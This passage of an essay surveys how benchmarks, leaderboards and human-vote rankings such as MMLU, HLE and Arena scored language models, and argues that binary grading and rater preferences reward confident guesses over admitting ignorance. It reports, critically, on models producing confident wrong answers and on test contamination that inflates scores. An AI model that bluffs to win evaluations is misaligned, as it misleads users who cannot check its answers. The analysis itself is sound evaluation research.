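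Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's opinion paper argues from examples, some of which show the limits of its argument. They readily accept that developers built cheaper models without any reward from the rankings. Such models save money, so developers had another reason to make them. DistilBERT, for example, a compressed version of BERT, was 40% smaller and 60% faster, and kept 97% of BERT's language ability as measured by benchmarks.

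Confident errors probably bring less pressure of this kind. Whoever runs a large model sees the electricity bill, but a reader who believes a plausible false date may never find out that it is wrong, and the model's developer is even less likely to hear of it. As one remedy, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest estimating what users value by recording which models they choose, or by asking what they would pay for an improvement. Either method would work fairly well for speed, which users can observe, but would undervalue accuracy wherever users can't recognise a mistake.

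"Utility Is in the Eye of the User" mainly proposed that leaderboards report resource use and other practical measures, and let each user set the weights and rank the models again. Dynabench later adopted a similar approach. Users who wanted a cautious model could have found one this way only if somebody had measured caution.

### A few tests for everyone

How widely the faults of one benchmark spread depends partly on how many researchers use it. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied this with data from Papers With Code, a website that linked machine-learning papers to their datasets and results. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis and face recognition. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. With n datasets, where xᵢ is the number of times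 researchers used dataset i, the version they used is

G = (the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2 × n × (n − 1) × average use).

A Gini coefficient of 0 means that researchers used every dataset equally, and 1 means that they used only one. If a task has four datasets, and one accounts for 70 of 100 recorded uses while the other three account for 10 each, the coefficient is 0.60 after correction for the small number of datasets. That was the median for all tasks in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015.

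Koch and colleagues found a weaker trend in language research than elsewhere, and its direction depended on how they set up the statistical model. In the median language task, papers took their datasets from other tasks 27.4% of the time, compared with 71.9% in the median computer vision task. Koch and colleagues thought that language data might be easier to collect and label, but left the question open. People often cite the study as evidence that the field crowded onto a few tests, but its support for that claim is weakest in language.

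"Reduced, Reused and Recycled" found that twelve institutions, including Stanford, Google and Microsoft, had introduced the datasets behind more than half of 43,140 recorded uses across machine learning. A small number of institutions therefore set the scoring rules for much of the field. This can help as well as harm. When Stanford's researchers made SQuAD 2.0 the main version, every group that wanted a place on the main leaderboard had to respond. A good rule in an obscure dataset would have changed much less.

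Koch and Peterson (2024) use interviews and computational analyses of AI's history to argue, in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, that benchmarking made AI an epistemic monoculture, a field with one dominant way of deciding what counts as knowledge. Benchmarking defined progress as higher accuracy, and deep learning suited that standard unusually well because researchers could raise its scores fairly reliably with more data and computing power.

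Other methods, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after about 2014, partly because the tests were narrow, according to Koch and Peterson. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of benchmark criticisms, quotes their explanation of authors' behaviour: "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones".

Deep learning may also have displaced the other methods because it worked better, including on problems outside the benchmarks. Koch and Peterson credit it with great achievements and consider the monoculture a challenge to the belief that science needs exploratory research to progress. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a related history covering 1956 to 2021, compares AI with fields where agreement grows slowly through peer review and citation, and where researchers weigh several virtues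 at once. A single score settles disputes faster, but it provides little support for an objection about something it doesn't measure.

Church and Kordoni, who have long experience in the field, criticise SOTA-chasing, by which they mean publishing papers that report record scores but add little of lasting value. They describe a 2019 shared task on question answering whose call for papers mentioned robustness, interpretability and error analysis, but whose own page began with a leaderboard and congratulated the winners. By contrast, participants in NIST's TREC evaluations sign an agreement not to advertise their results, because the organisers want groups to learn from one another's methods. Organisers could therefore choose how much to emphasise winning, but two cases are too few to show what most of them did.

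Researchers still make this complaint. *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers* (Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis, 2024) uses an analysis of computational linguistics papers to criticise the field's growing obsession with tables of numbers. *Position* (2026) argues that machine learning papers should be judged by their ideas instead of by small gains on a leaderboard.

### Disagreement about what the scores measured

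Researchers have to agree that something is a failure before anyone can penalise it. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Daumé III and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 46 people who worked with language technology, 32 of them academic researchers. Respondents rated, from 1 to 6, how clearly the field defined each of eight common tasks and how good the usual datasets and metrics for each task were.

No task received the top clarity rating from every respondent. Respondents generally thought translation was well defined but its metrics were poor, although a study of 769 translation papers had found that almost all of them used BLEU. Clarity ratings for natural language inference ranged from 2 to 6. The sample is small and the questions were about benchmarks in general, so we can't infer from the answers what respondents thought of BLEU or MultiNLI. The answers suggest, however, that people kept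 reporting scores they had limited faith in.

Subramonian and colleagues attribute some disputes over benchmarks to disagreement about the task itself. In natural language inference, for example, researchers may disagree about whether a system that picks the right label from clues in the hypothesis has done the task. Benchmarks can also change how people understand a task. Subramonian and colleagues suggest that SQuAD shifted the common view of question answering from searching for information to reading a given passage. Every question in the first version of SQuAD had an answer in the passage, so a researcher who learned the task from it had no reason to think a system should be able to answer "I don't know".

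A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity. They warn that a weak link between a test and what it is meant to measure can mislead research and policy, and they offer a checklist for benchmark designers. Binary grading weakens this link in a test of knowledge because it also rewards guessing.

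### Why the rankings often hold up

By the usual rules of statistics, public leaderboards should have become useless, because a test set gives a fair estimate only if developers don't keep using it to choose between systems. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 1,000 sheets of random answers. If they reverse all the answers on the sheets that score below 50% and then combine the sheets by majority vote, the combined sheet will score about 60% on that test, but it would score only about 50% on new questions.

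Researchers put their test sets on the internet and competed over them for years. Moritz Hardt (2025) of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems calls benchmarks the mistake that made machine learning: "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." His book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, sets out the standard criticisms, including gaming and poor transfer to the real world, and then examines why benchmarks succeeded so well despite them.

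In *Are We Learning Yet?*, a review of 107 papers about evaluation, Liao, Taori and colleagues summarise experiments that retested old systems on fresh data. The experiments showed that years of reusing the same tests had caused little or no overfitting, meaning the tuning of a system to the particular items in a test. This was true of SQuAD, the image benchmarks MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the Netflix competition and more than 100 Kaggle contests. Most of the experiments concerned classification, and Liao and colleagues caution that overfitting may be worse in other kinds of task.

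The same review found many cases of apparent progress that disappeared on inspection, often because researchers had compared a carefully tuned new system with a poorly tuned old one. In document search, a method from 2004 outperformed all the neural systems developed up to 2019. On one translation dataset, the top two systems differed by only 0.14 BLEU points, far less than the differences unreported settings could cause.

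Long reuse of test sets therefore did less damage than theory allowed, while careless comparison did more than a reader of the tables would have guessed. We can infer little about confident errors from either finding. Liao and colleagues distinguish whether a result holds on similar data from whether it carries over to other problems. SQuAD systems' results held on similar data but did not carry over when Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence. A ranking under binary grading can be just as repeatable. If a system that always guesses leads a cautious one on one large set of questions, it will probably lead on the next set too, which gives developers a dependable reason to prefer guessing.

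Defenders of benchmarks also argue that scores are fairer than reputation. Like the DARPA evaluations, benchmarks let an unknown group prove that it had a good system. Senior researchers told Gururaja and colleagues that before benchmarks took over, the field had centred on a few American institutions, everyone knew everyone, and research groups won attention with impressive demonstrations. Some missed the trust and "patient money" of that period. Others said benchmarks had brought people together to exchange ideas and had helped the field abandon elegant methods that didn't work.

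Benchmarks helped neural networks gain acceptance once the networks scored well, but gave their supporters little help before then. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' views, Andrew Gordon Wilson says that deep learning carried a stigma until striking results on ImageNet, a benchmark everyone understood, began to change minds. Some of Gururaja's interviewees said that neural networks were neglected before 2011 because of the demand for immediate results.

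Koch and colleagues also see both a benefit and a drawback when rich institutions pay to collect and label data. Poorer groups can compete without that expense, but the institutions gain prestige and influence over what those groups work on. Researchers could try to test whether benchmarks made it easier for outsiders to publish by comparing who got papers accepted before and after benchmarks spread, but these studies rely on recollection instead.

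### Little direct evidence about confident errors

None of the 32 statements in the survey by Michael and colleagues concerned wrong answers, calibration or abstention. The 88% who thought the field focused too much on benchmarks might include people who worried about confident errors, but others may have been thinking of energy use, dull papers or the neglect of linguistics. Subramonian's respondents rated the quality of metrics without saying what a better metric would penalise. Birhane's team recorded whether papers mentioned harms, a category that covered surveillance and faked video as well as misleading output.

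The case that the community tolerated confident errors therefore has to combine two kinds of evidence. The surveys and interviews indicate that authors pursued higher scores and expected reviewers to want them. Under the rules of most well-known benchmarks, a wrong answer scored no lower than a blank. It seems safe to infer from this evidence that a system that guessed was at no disadvantage when its authors tried to publish. An experiment could test this inference by sending reviewers two versions of the same paper, one describing a system with slightly more right answers and the other a system with far fewer wrong ones.

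Reviewers accepted studies of failures such as invented objects in captions, unsupported summaries and shortcuts in natural language inference, as well as methods for helping a question-answering system decline to answer. Kamath and colleagues could show the value of such a method because they chose their own measure instead of relying on the SQuAD 1.1 score.

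## Exam-style tests of large language models, 2020 to 2025

Systems on the GLUE leaderboard had usually trained on many labelled examples of each task. GPT-3 and later models could attempt a new task after reading a few examples in the prompt, the text a user gives a model. Researchers therefore began to test models with the kinds of exams people take. The best-known of these tests was Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), which a team at the University of California, Berkeley, released in 2020. Its questions cover 57 subjects and have four possible answers each. The headline score is the percentage of questions the model gets right.

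Exam results were cheap to produce and easy to understand, but at first they were hard to compare because companies often published scores without the code that generated them. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, set up the Open LLM Leaderboard to test every model on the same questions in the same way. MMLU was one of its first four tests. Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*, a 2024 interview with the leaderboard's lead maintainer, reports that the leaderboard quickly became the de facto standard for open models, with over two million visitors and more than 7,500 models tested.

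### Why "I don't know" can't score on MMLU

One MMLU question is about how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The options are (A) through transporter proteins called GLUT4, (B) only when insulin is present, (C) through hexokinase and (D) through a different family of transporters. The answer is A.

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes three programs for marking such questions. The Berkeley team's program compares only the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next word, and takes the highest as the model's answer. If the correct answer is A, a model could give 60% to "I", the start of "I don't know", 5% to A, and less to the other three letters, and still get the point. If it had given B 6%, the program would have marked it wrong. In both cases, the score would not show that the model would probably have declined to answer. In one of Hugging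 Face's examples, a model gained a point although the word it would have produced was "Zygote".

The second program, from Stanford University's HELM project, lets the model write its answer and compares it with the correct letter, so "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong letter. The third, from the research group EleutherAI, originally compared the probabilities of the four answers written out in full, which again left the model no way to abstain. Under all three programs, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average.

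The choice of program also changed the rankings. Meta's LLaMA-65B led another open model, Falcon-40B, by seven or eight points under the Berkeley and Stanford programs, but trailed it by 48.8% to 52.7% under EleutherAI's. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's program, and people soon asked why LLaMA's score was so far below the one Meta had published. EleutherAI's program was then rewritten to match the original. Hugging Face's account of the discrepancy covers details as small as an extra space in one of the prompts, but it doesn't discuss abstention.

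### Harder exams, marked the same way

By 2024 the best models on Hugging Face's leaderboard were reaching the human baseline on MMLU. Researchers had also found errors in MMLU's answer key and questions with no right answer. The company's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* announced a second version of the leaderboard with six new tests. One was MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question instead of four and requires more reasoning. Another was GPQA (Google-Proof Q&A), whose science questions were meant to be manageable for specialists and very hard for everyone else. Most models at the time scored close to chance on GPQA.

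Hugging Face also rescaled the scores before averaging them, so that random guessing earned 0 and a perfect paper 100:

rescaled score = 100 × (raw score − chance score)/(100 − chance score).

Rescaling scores so that random guessing earns zero still rewards guessing, because the same formula applies whether or not a model guessed. Suppose a model knows the answers to 50 of 100 ten-option questions. If it guesses the rest, it should get about 5 more right, for a raw score of 55 and a rescaled score of 50. If the test allowed blanks and the model left the rest unanswered, its rescaled score would be about 44. Subtracting one ninth of a point for each wrong answer, instead of rescaling, would make the score 50 in both cases.

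Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was harder still. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that nearly 1,000 specialists wrote its questions, with $500,000 in prizes for the best. The subjects range from Roman inscriptions to hummingbird tendons. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short, exact answer, which another language model checks against the key.

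Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) first tried each question on several leading models, and the organisers rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer, and reviewers cut these to a public set of 2,500. This selection partly explains the models' low scores. The HLE paper attributed some of the few right answers to lucky guesses, and warned that small gains near zero were weak evidence of progress.

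Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) uses the percentage of right answers as its main score, so a model that admitted ignorance on every question would have come last. Its questions were chosen because models get them wrong, so they would have been a good test of whether models can admit ignorance.

### TruthfulQA loses its written answers

Several benchmark designers tried to measure more than accuracy. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They were concerned that a model trained to imitate human text would learn human misconceptions, and that a larger model would learn them better.

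Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I don't know" and "No comment" both passed. A model that replied "No comment" to every question would score 100% for truthfulness, so they also judged whether each answer was informative. The person who served as their human baseline answered 94% of questions truthfully, and 87% both truthfully and informatively.

| Model | Truthful | Informative | Both |
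|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, smallest version | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, largest version | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, largest version, with a prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |

The larger model was less truthful than the smaller one, as Lin and colleagues had predicted. The last two rows are more relevant to abstention. Changing the prompt nearly tripled the share of truthful answers, but the share that were both truthful and informative rose by only about three points. Most of the gain came from true but uninformative replies, which rose from about 2% of the total to about 37%. So in 2021 a developer could already get a model to withhold many of its false answers just by rewording the prompt. A test that counted only right answers would have recorded almost none of this change.

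Lin and colleagues judged the written answers themselves, which took a lot of work. They trained a version of GPT-3 to do the judging, and it agreed with them on 88% to 96% of answers from the main GPT-3 models. They also offered multiple-choice versions. In one of these, later known as MC2, the model writes nothing. A program calculates how likely the model is to produce each answer on a prepared list, and the score is

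(total probability of the true answers)/(total probability of all the listed answers).

Outside groups often used multiple choice because it took few resources to run. The Open LLM Leaderboard also used it. In a forum thread started by paopao0226, *what kind of task does TruthfulQA eval?*, another user compared the leaderboard's scores with published ones and found that they matched the MC2 scores.

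MC2 kept a little of the original credit for abstaining. For a question about which company makes the best razor, the list of true answers includes "I have no comment", so a model inclined to give that reply would score higher. But a model could not abstain on questions whose lists contained no such reply, and the score no longer measured informativeness. A reader who knew that TruthfulQA accepted "I don't know" could easily have misunderstood what the leaderboard's TruthfulQA column measured.

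Multiple choice had another weakness. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by the benchmark's creators, explains that several wrong options might be paraphrases of one another, so a model shown the whole list could do well by picking the odd one out. The paper's tests suggested that models had not exploited this much, but it still recommended a new version with one right and one wrong answer. That version does not let a model abstain either.

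Hugging Face dropped TruthfulQA from the leaderboard in 2024. Some developers had included its questions in their training data, so a high score was no longer evidence that a model was truthful in general. This was a good reason to retire the test, but none of the six replacements measured truthfulness.

### Calibration and abstention in the small print

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) reported calibration alongside accuracy when it began in 2022. By 2025 it had grown to hundreds of evaluations across several leaderboards. The first one listed, HELM Capabilities, combined five tests. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) examined how each test was scored in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. None of the scores measured calibration; four graded whether the model's output was correct or followed instructions, and the fifth graded the overall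 quality of its reply.

HELM's organisers had picked these tests for being recent, clear, widely adopted, reproducible and still difficult for the best models. These criteria are sensible, but a test can meet all of them without giving any credit for caution. HELM did include questions elsewhere to which "I don't know" is the right answer. The social bias test on its safety leaderboard includes a question that describes a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb. As in SQuAD 2.0, a model gets credit for identifying that the text lacks the answer, not for expressing uncertainty about its own knowledge.

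SimpleQA, which Jason Wei and colleagues released in 2024, came closer to measuring that kind of doubt. It has 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. A language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Together, the three figures show how often a model was wrong and how often it declined to answer, as the "No Answer" counts did in the air-travel tests.

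But three figures don't give a single ranking of models, and Kalai and colleagues write that people often quote SimpleQA's accuracy as the headline score, contrary to its creators' intentions. They give Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example. Used this way, SimpleQA becomes another test with binary grading. In one comparison, a model that answered more than three quarters of the questions wrongly had slightly higher accuracy than one that usually declined to answer.

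"Humanity's Last Exam" (HLE) borrowed SimpleQA's method of asking models for their confidence. Each model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and the calibration error is roughly the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that claimed 90% confidence in every answer but got only 5% right would have a calibration error of 85%.

| Model | Right answers | Calibration error |
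|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% |

These calibration errors are very large. Most of the models got nearly every question wrong but were almost always confident in their answers. Ranking them by calibration error instead of accuracy would still have put GPT-5 first and GPT-4o last, and only two pairs of adjacent models would have swapped or nearly swapped places.

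The two columns are linked, because a model that is always very confident will have a smaller calibration error if it gets more answers right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error was 16 points lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's, but its accuracy was 17 points higher, so its confidence may have been just as high. GPT-5's error was 39 points lower than GPT-4o's and its accuracy only about 23 points higher, which suggests that its confidence was also lower.

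*Humanity's Last Exam* reported and discussed both accuracy and calibration error, but readers of a leaderboard might see only one. In April 2025, Scale AI's leaderboard *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) ranked models by accuracy and gave a margin of error for each score, but no calibration figure.

Kalai and colleagues argue that calibration error would be a poor measure of hallucination even if people looked at it. A model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero, while one that answered every question correctly with the same confidence would have an error of 100% despite never hallucinating.

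Both examples are valid, but the first does less to undermine calibration error as a measure of confident errors. Somebody who reads "1632, but I have 0% confidence in this" has been warned. Kalai and colleagues reply that some users ignore such warnings, and that in many applications withholding the answer would be better. A more practical problem is that HLE requires every model to state its confidence as a number. Chatbot users rarely request one, so a model could be well calibrated on HLE and still give them no sign of doubt.

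### Ten evaluations on four leaderboards

Kalai and colleagues wanted to know how common binary grading was among the tests that developers cared about. In June 2025, two of them, Adam Kalai and Edwin Zhang, selected four popular leaderboards. HELM Capabilities combined five existing tests and the second Open LLM Leaderboard combined six, with three in common. SWE-bench and HLE were tests with their own leaderboards, which brought the total to ten different evaluations.

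| Evaluation | What the model has to do | Leaderboard | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer multiple-choice questions in many subjects | HELM, Open LLM | None |
| GPQA | Answer multiple-choice science questions | HELM, Open LLM | None |
| IFEval | Follow instructions about length, format and so on | HELM, Open LLM | None |
| Omni-MATH | Solve olympiad mathematics problems | HELM | None |
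| WildBench | Reply to requests from real users | HELM | Minimal |
| BBH | Complete 23 hard reasoning and language tasks | Open LLM | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Solve hard school competition problems | Open LLM | None |
| MuSR | Reason through long puzzles, such as murder mysteries | Open LLM | None |
| SWE-bench | Fix reported faults in software | Its own | None |
| HLE | Answer specialists' questions | Its own | None |

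IFEval is a slightly odd case because it checks the form of a reply rather than its truth. "I don't know" would satisfy an instruction to avoid commas, but not one to write 300 words. Kalai and colleagues thought an abstention could conceivably pass but was unlikely to.

Even WildBench, the only exception, may score a made-up answer above "I don't know". A language model marks each reply from 1 to 10. Its instructions reserve 3 and 4 for replies that don't help the user in a meaningful way, which would probably include "I don't know". A fair reply with some problems, which can include factual errors and hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. The reply with the lower mark might therefore serve the user better.

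Automatic judges can also give bluffing more credit than the scoring rules allow. Several of the ten evaluations use a language model to decide whether an answer is right, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such judges sometimes accept long, incorrect solutions, even in mathematics. Their proof that guessing is the best policy under binary grading doesn't depend on these errors, since it assumes that the grader makes no mistakes.

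The sample of ten evaluations is small, and the researchers chose it themselves after forming the view it supports. They selected evaluations for popularity and did not describe a systematic search. Three of the four authors work or worked for OpenAI, which might prefer to attribute hallucination partly to scoring rules used across the field. The sample also leaves out rankings based on users' votes, as well as SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, which do record abstentions. The finding that nine of the ten gave no credit for abstaining therefore doesn't establish the proportion in the field.

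I would still expect a different choice of popular exams to give a similar result.

The scoring rules are public, and the tests were well known. Google reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on GPQA, SWE-bench and HLE, OpenAI published scores on many of the same tests, and the 2025 AI Index included six of the ten or closely related tests.

Binary grading is also easier to defend for some of the ten benchmarks than for others. A developer who runs SWE-bench wants to know how many software faults a model can fix, and a count of successful repairs measures this. It doesn't show how often the model would present a broken repair as finished, which matters once people use the model at work. Ignoring wrong answers is harder to justify on GPQA and HLE, where the answers are facts and conclusions that most readers can't check.

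### Which exams still counted in late 2026

Most of these exams lost their importance because models became too good at them. "Humanity's Last Exam" noted that leading models had passed 90% on MMLU. The Open LLM Leaderboard closed in March 2025, when burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face that it was "completed, retired, dead" and recommended a list of other leaderboards, starting with one based on users' votes. Kalai and colleagues still included the Open LLM Leaderboard in their review because it had been so influential.

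The company Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an index of model ability, and its successive versions show how quickly exams went out of use. Version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro but kept HLE and GPQA Diamond, a selection of GPQA questions, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. By late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed all three as legacy evaluations. The index had reached version 5.0, which included neither TruthfulQA nor SimpleQA. In most of its nine tests, models carried out work such as writing software or automating office tasks.

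HLE had not quite reached its ceiling. The highest score Artificial Analysis recorded on its text questions was 55.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, about two years after GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the full set. A shorter version, HLE-Diamond, replaced it in the index. HLE-Diamond has 500 questions on reasoning and 500 on knowledge, and makes up 10% of the total. It gives a wrong answer the same score as a blank, although the index also includes AA-Omniscience, which counts wrong answers separately.

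## Rankings by human vote and the preference for confident answers, 2022 to 2025

Developers can't use an answer key to grade much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a cover letter or a holiday plan, because it has no single right answer. They therefore also ask people which of two replies they prefer. From about 2022 developers widely used such choices to train chatbots, and from 2023 a public website, Chatbot Arena, used them to rank chatbots. Voters can reward qualities that tests with answer keys don't measure, including admitting doubt. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, and they may then judge a reply by how knowledgeable it sounds.

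### How votes become a ranking

LMSYS, a research organisation, opened Chatbot Arena in April 2023. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt and sees replies from two models chosen by the site. The visitor then picks the better reply, calls a tie or rejects both as bad, and only afterwards learns the models' names (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people in the site's first nine months.

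A plain percentage of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every model a score and predicts each contest from the difference between two scores. On the scale that the leaderboard uses,

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400)).

A computer finds the scores that best fit all the votes. If model A has 1,400 points and model B has 1,300, A should win 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) of their contests, or about 64%. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one.

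These scores are relative, so if two models both invent an answer and the voter notices, they can't both lose ground to each other. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) recalculated rankings from Arena data and left out the "both are bad" votes.

The formula contains no price for a wrong answer, but the voters' habits imply one. Suppose one model gives an answer that has probability p of being right, and the other admits that it doesn't know. A share c of voters check the facts, and choose the answer if it is right and the admission if it is wrong. Everyone else chooses the answer. The answer then wins with probability (1 − c) + c × p, which is above one half when

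p > 1 − 1/(2c).

If every voter checked, the break-even threshold would be 50%, the same as under the double weight in the air-travel tests. If 80% checked, it would be 37.5%. If fewer than half checked, even an answer that was certainly wrong would win most of the votes. Real voters are less predictable, and some would reward candour without checking. But this calculation shows how voting can penalise caution more than binary-graded exams do, because a false answer can beat "I don't know" in a vote, while in those exams both score zero.

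### Errors that raters miss

To test the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students rejudge 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models. The students checked facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per battle. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed the gap mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

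The voters still picked the better model overall, but by a smaller margin. GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama-2-13B in 81% of their verdicts, compared with 89% of one student's verdicts and 87% of the other's. Because GPT-4-Turbo was clearly stronger than both opponents, the test can't show how well voters separate two models of similar quality.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied whether tone affects which errors people notice. They had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added hidden instructions that made some replies cautious and others authoritative. Crowd workers then marked the errors in each reply. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 of the replies themselves to estimate the true error rates.

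| Hidden instruction | Replies with factual errors, according to crowd workers | Replies with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative replies had the most errors and the cautious replies the fewest, but the crowd workers reported the reverse. They had been told to use Wikipedia or Google, so Arena voters, who get no such instruction, may well do worse.

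The researchers acknowledge that their own ratings are not a perfect standard. The cautious replies also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. That may explain why they contained fewer errors, but not why the crowd workers thought they contained more.

In an earlier experiment on 900 texts, Hosking and colleagues had one group rate overall quality from 1 to 5 and another group mark ten kinds of fault. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less. A model that declined whenever it was unsure would therefore have risked a larger drop in its ratings than the factual errors it avoided would have caused.

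Ratings of quality and assertiveness rose together, with a correlation of 0.68, although good replies may simply sound more assured. The link was weaker for some models. Command 52B sounded less assertive than Llama 2 at the same rated quality. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, which made Command 52B.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had bad grammar.

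### Reward models that mark down doubt

Reward models learn from judgements like these, so they can pass the raters' preferences on to the chatbots they help to train. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested a reward model released by the OpenAssistant project. They paired questions about capital cities with the openings of possible replies, such as "I think it's", so that only the wording could affect the score. On average, plain openings scored 4.03, openings that stressed certainty scored 0.82, and openings that expressed doubt scored −1.86.

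Zhou and colleagues then looked at four sets of comparisons behind this reward model. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The raters preferred plain statements to expressions of either doubt or certainty.

These differences are small, and they don't prove that the doubtful wording caused the rejections. A writer who is unsure is more often wrong, so raters may have rejected some hedged texts for their errors. *One Bias After Another* (2026) avoided this problem by comparing wrong answers with wrong answers. All the newer reward models it tested significantly preferred direct wrong answers to hedged ones. When the right answer contained an expression of doubt, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A correction reduced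 the bias in every model, and the corrected models favoured expressions of doubt more strongly where they were less certain.

Readers take plain statements as confident. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 25 people saw only the opening of a chatbot's reply to a hard question about a capital city, then decided whether to rely on the chatbot or look up the answer. They relied on it about 90% of the time when it said it was certain, and about as often when it made a plain statement. When it expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

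People also made good use of doubt when they could see the results. In a game of 50 rounds, players gained a point for relying on a right answer from a chatbot, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up, so the threshold for relying on an answer was again 50%. When the chatbot expressed doubt only about its wrong answers, players made the right decision 97% of the time. When it gave five wrong answers with certainty in the first 20 rounds, players made the right decision only 86% of the time in the later rounds, even though its confidence was reliable again by then. Raters usually never find out which answer was wrong, so they may mark down expressions of doubt that would help them as users.

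Zhou and colleagues found that versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 not trained on human preferences expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the versions with that training expressed certainty more often. This fits the idea that raters' choices made the models more assertive, but the versions also differed in other ways.

### Taking style out of the score

The Arena's organisers knew that presentation won votes. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds the differences in length and formatting between two replies to the Bradley–Terry calculation. The length feature, before a final rescaling, is

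(length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B).

The calculation estimates how much length, headings, bold type and lists each sway voters, and gives every model the score it would be expected to have without those advantages. Twenty extra words count for much more in a 40-word reply than in a 520-word one.

Length influenced votes most, with a coefficient of 0.249, about eight times the largest coefficient for a formatting feature. Adjusting for length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top model stayed the same. LMSYS warned that longer replies may also be better, for example when they include reasoning, so the adjustment could remove credit for some real quality as well as for padding.

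In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the analysis to emojis and emotional tone. A language model sorted replies into five tones, with "neutral" defined as calm, factual and objective. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral replies lost to every other tone except mildly negative. After adjustment for tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose.

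A friendly reply can still admit doubt, so cheerfulness and confidence are separate traits. LMSYS had suggested that words associated with refusal could be another feature, but neither version of the adjustment included them or expressions of doubt. Developers therefore can't use the published coefficients to work out how many points a model would lose by admitting ignorance.

### Choosing the version that voters like

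The Arena also let companies test unreleased models on its visitors. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data that included two million battles and found that a few companies tested many versions privately and published only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

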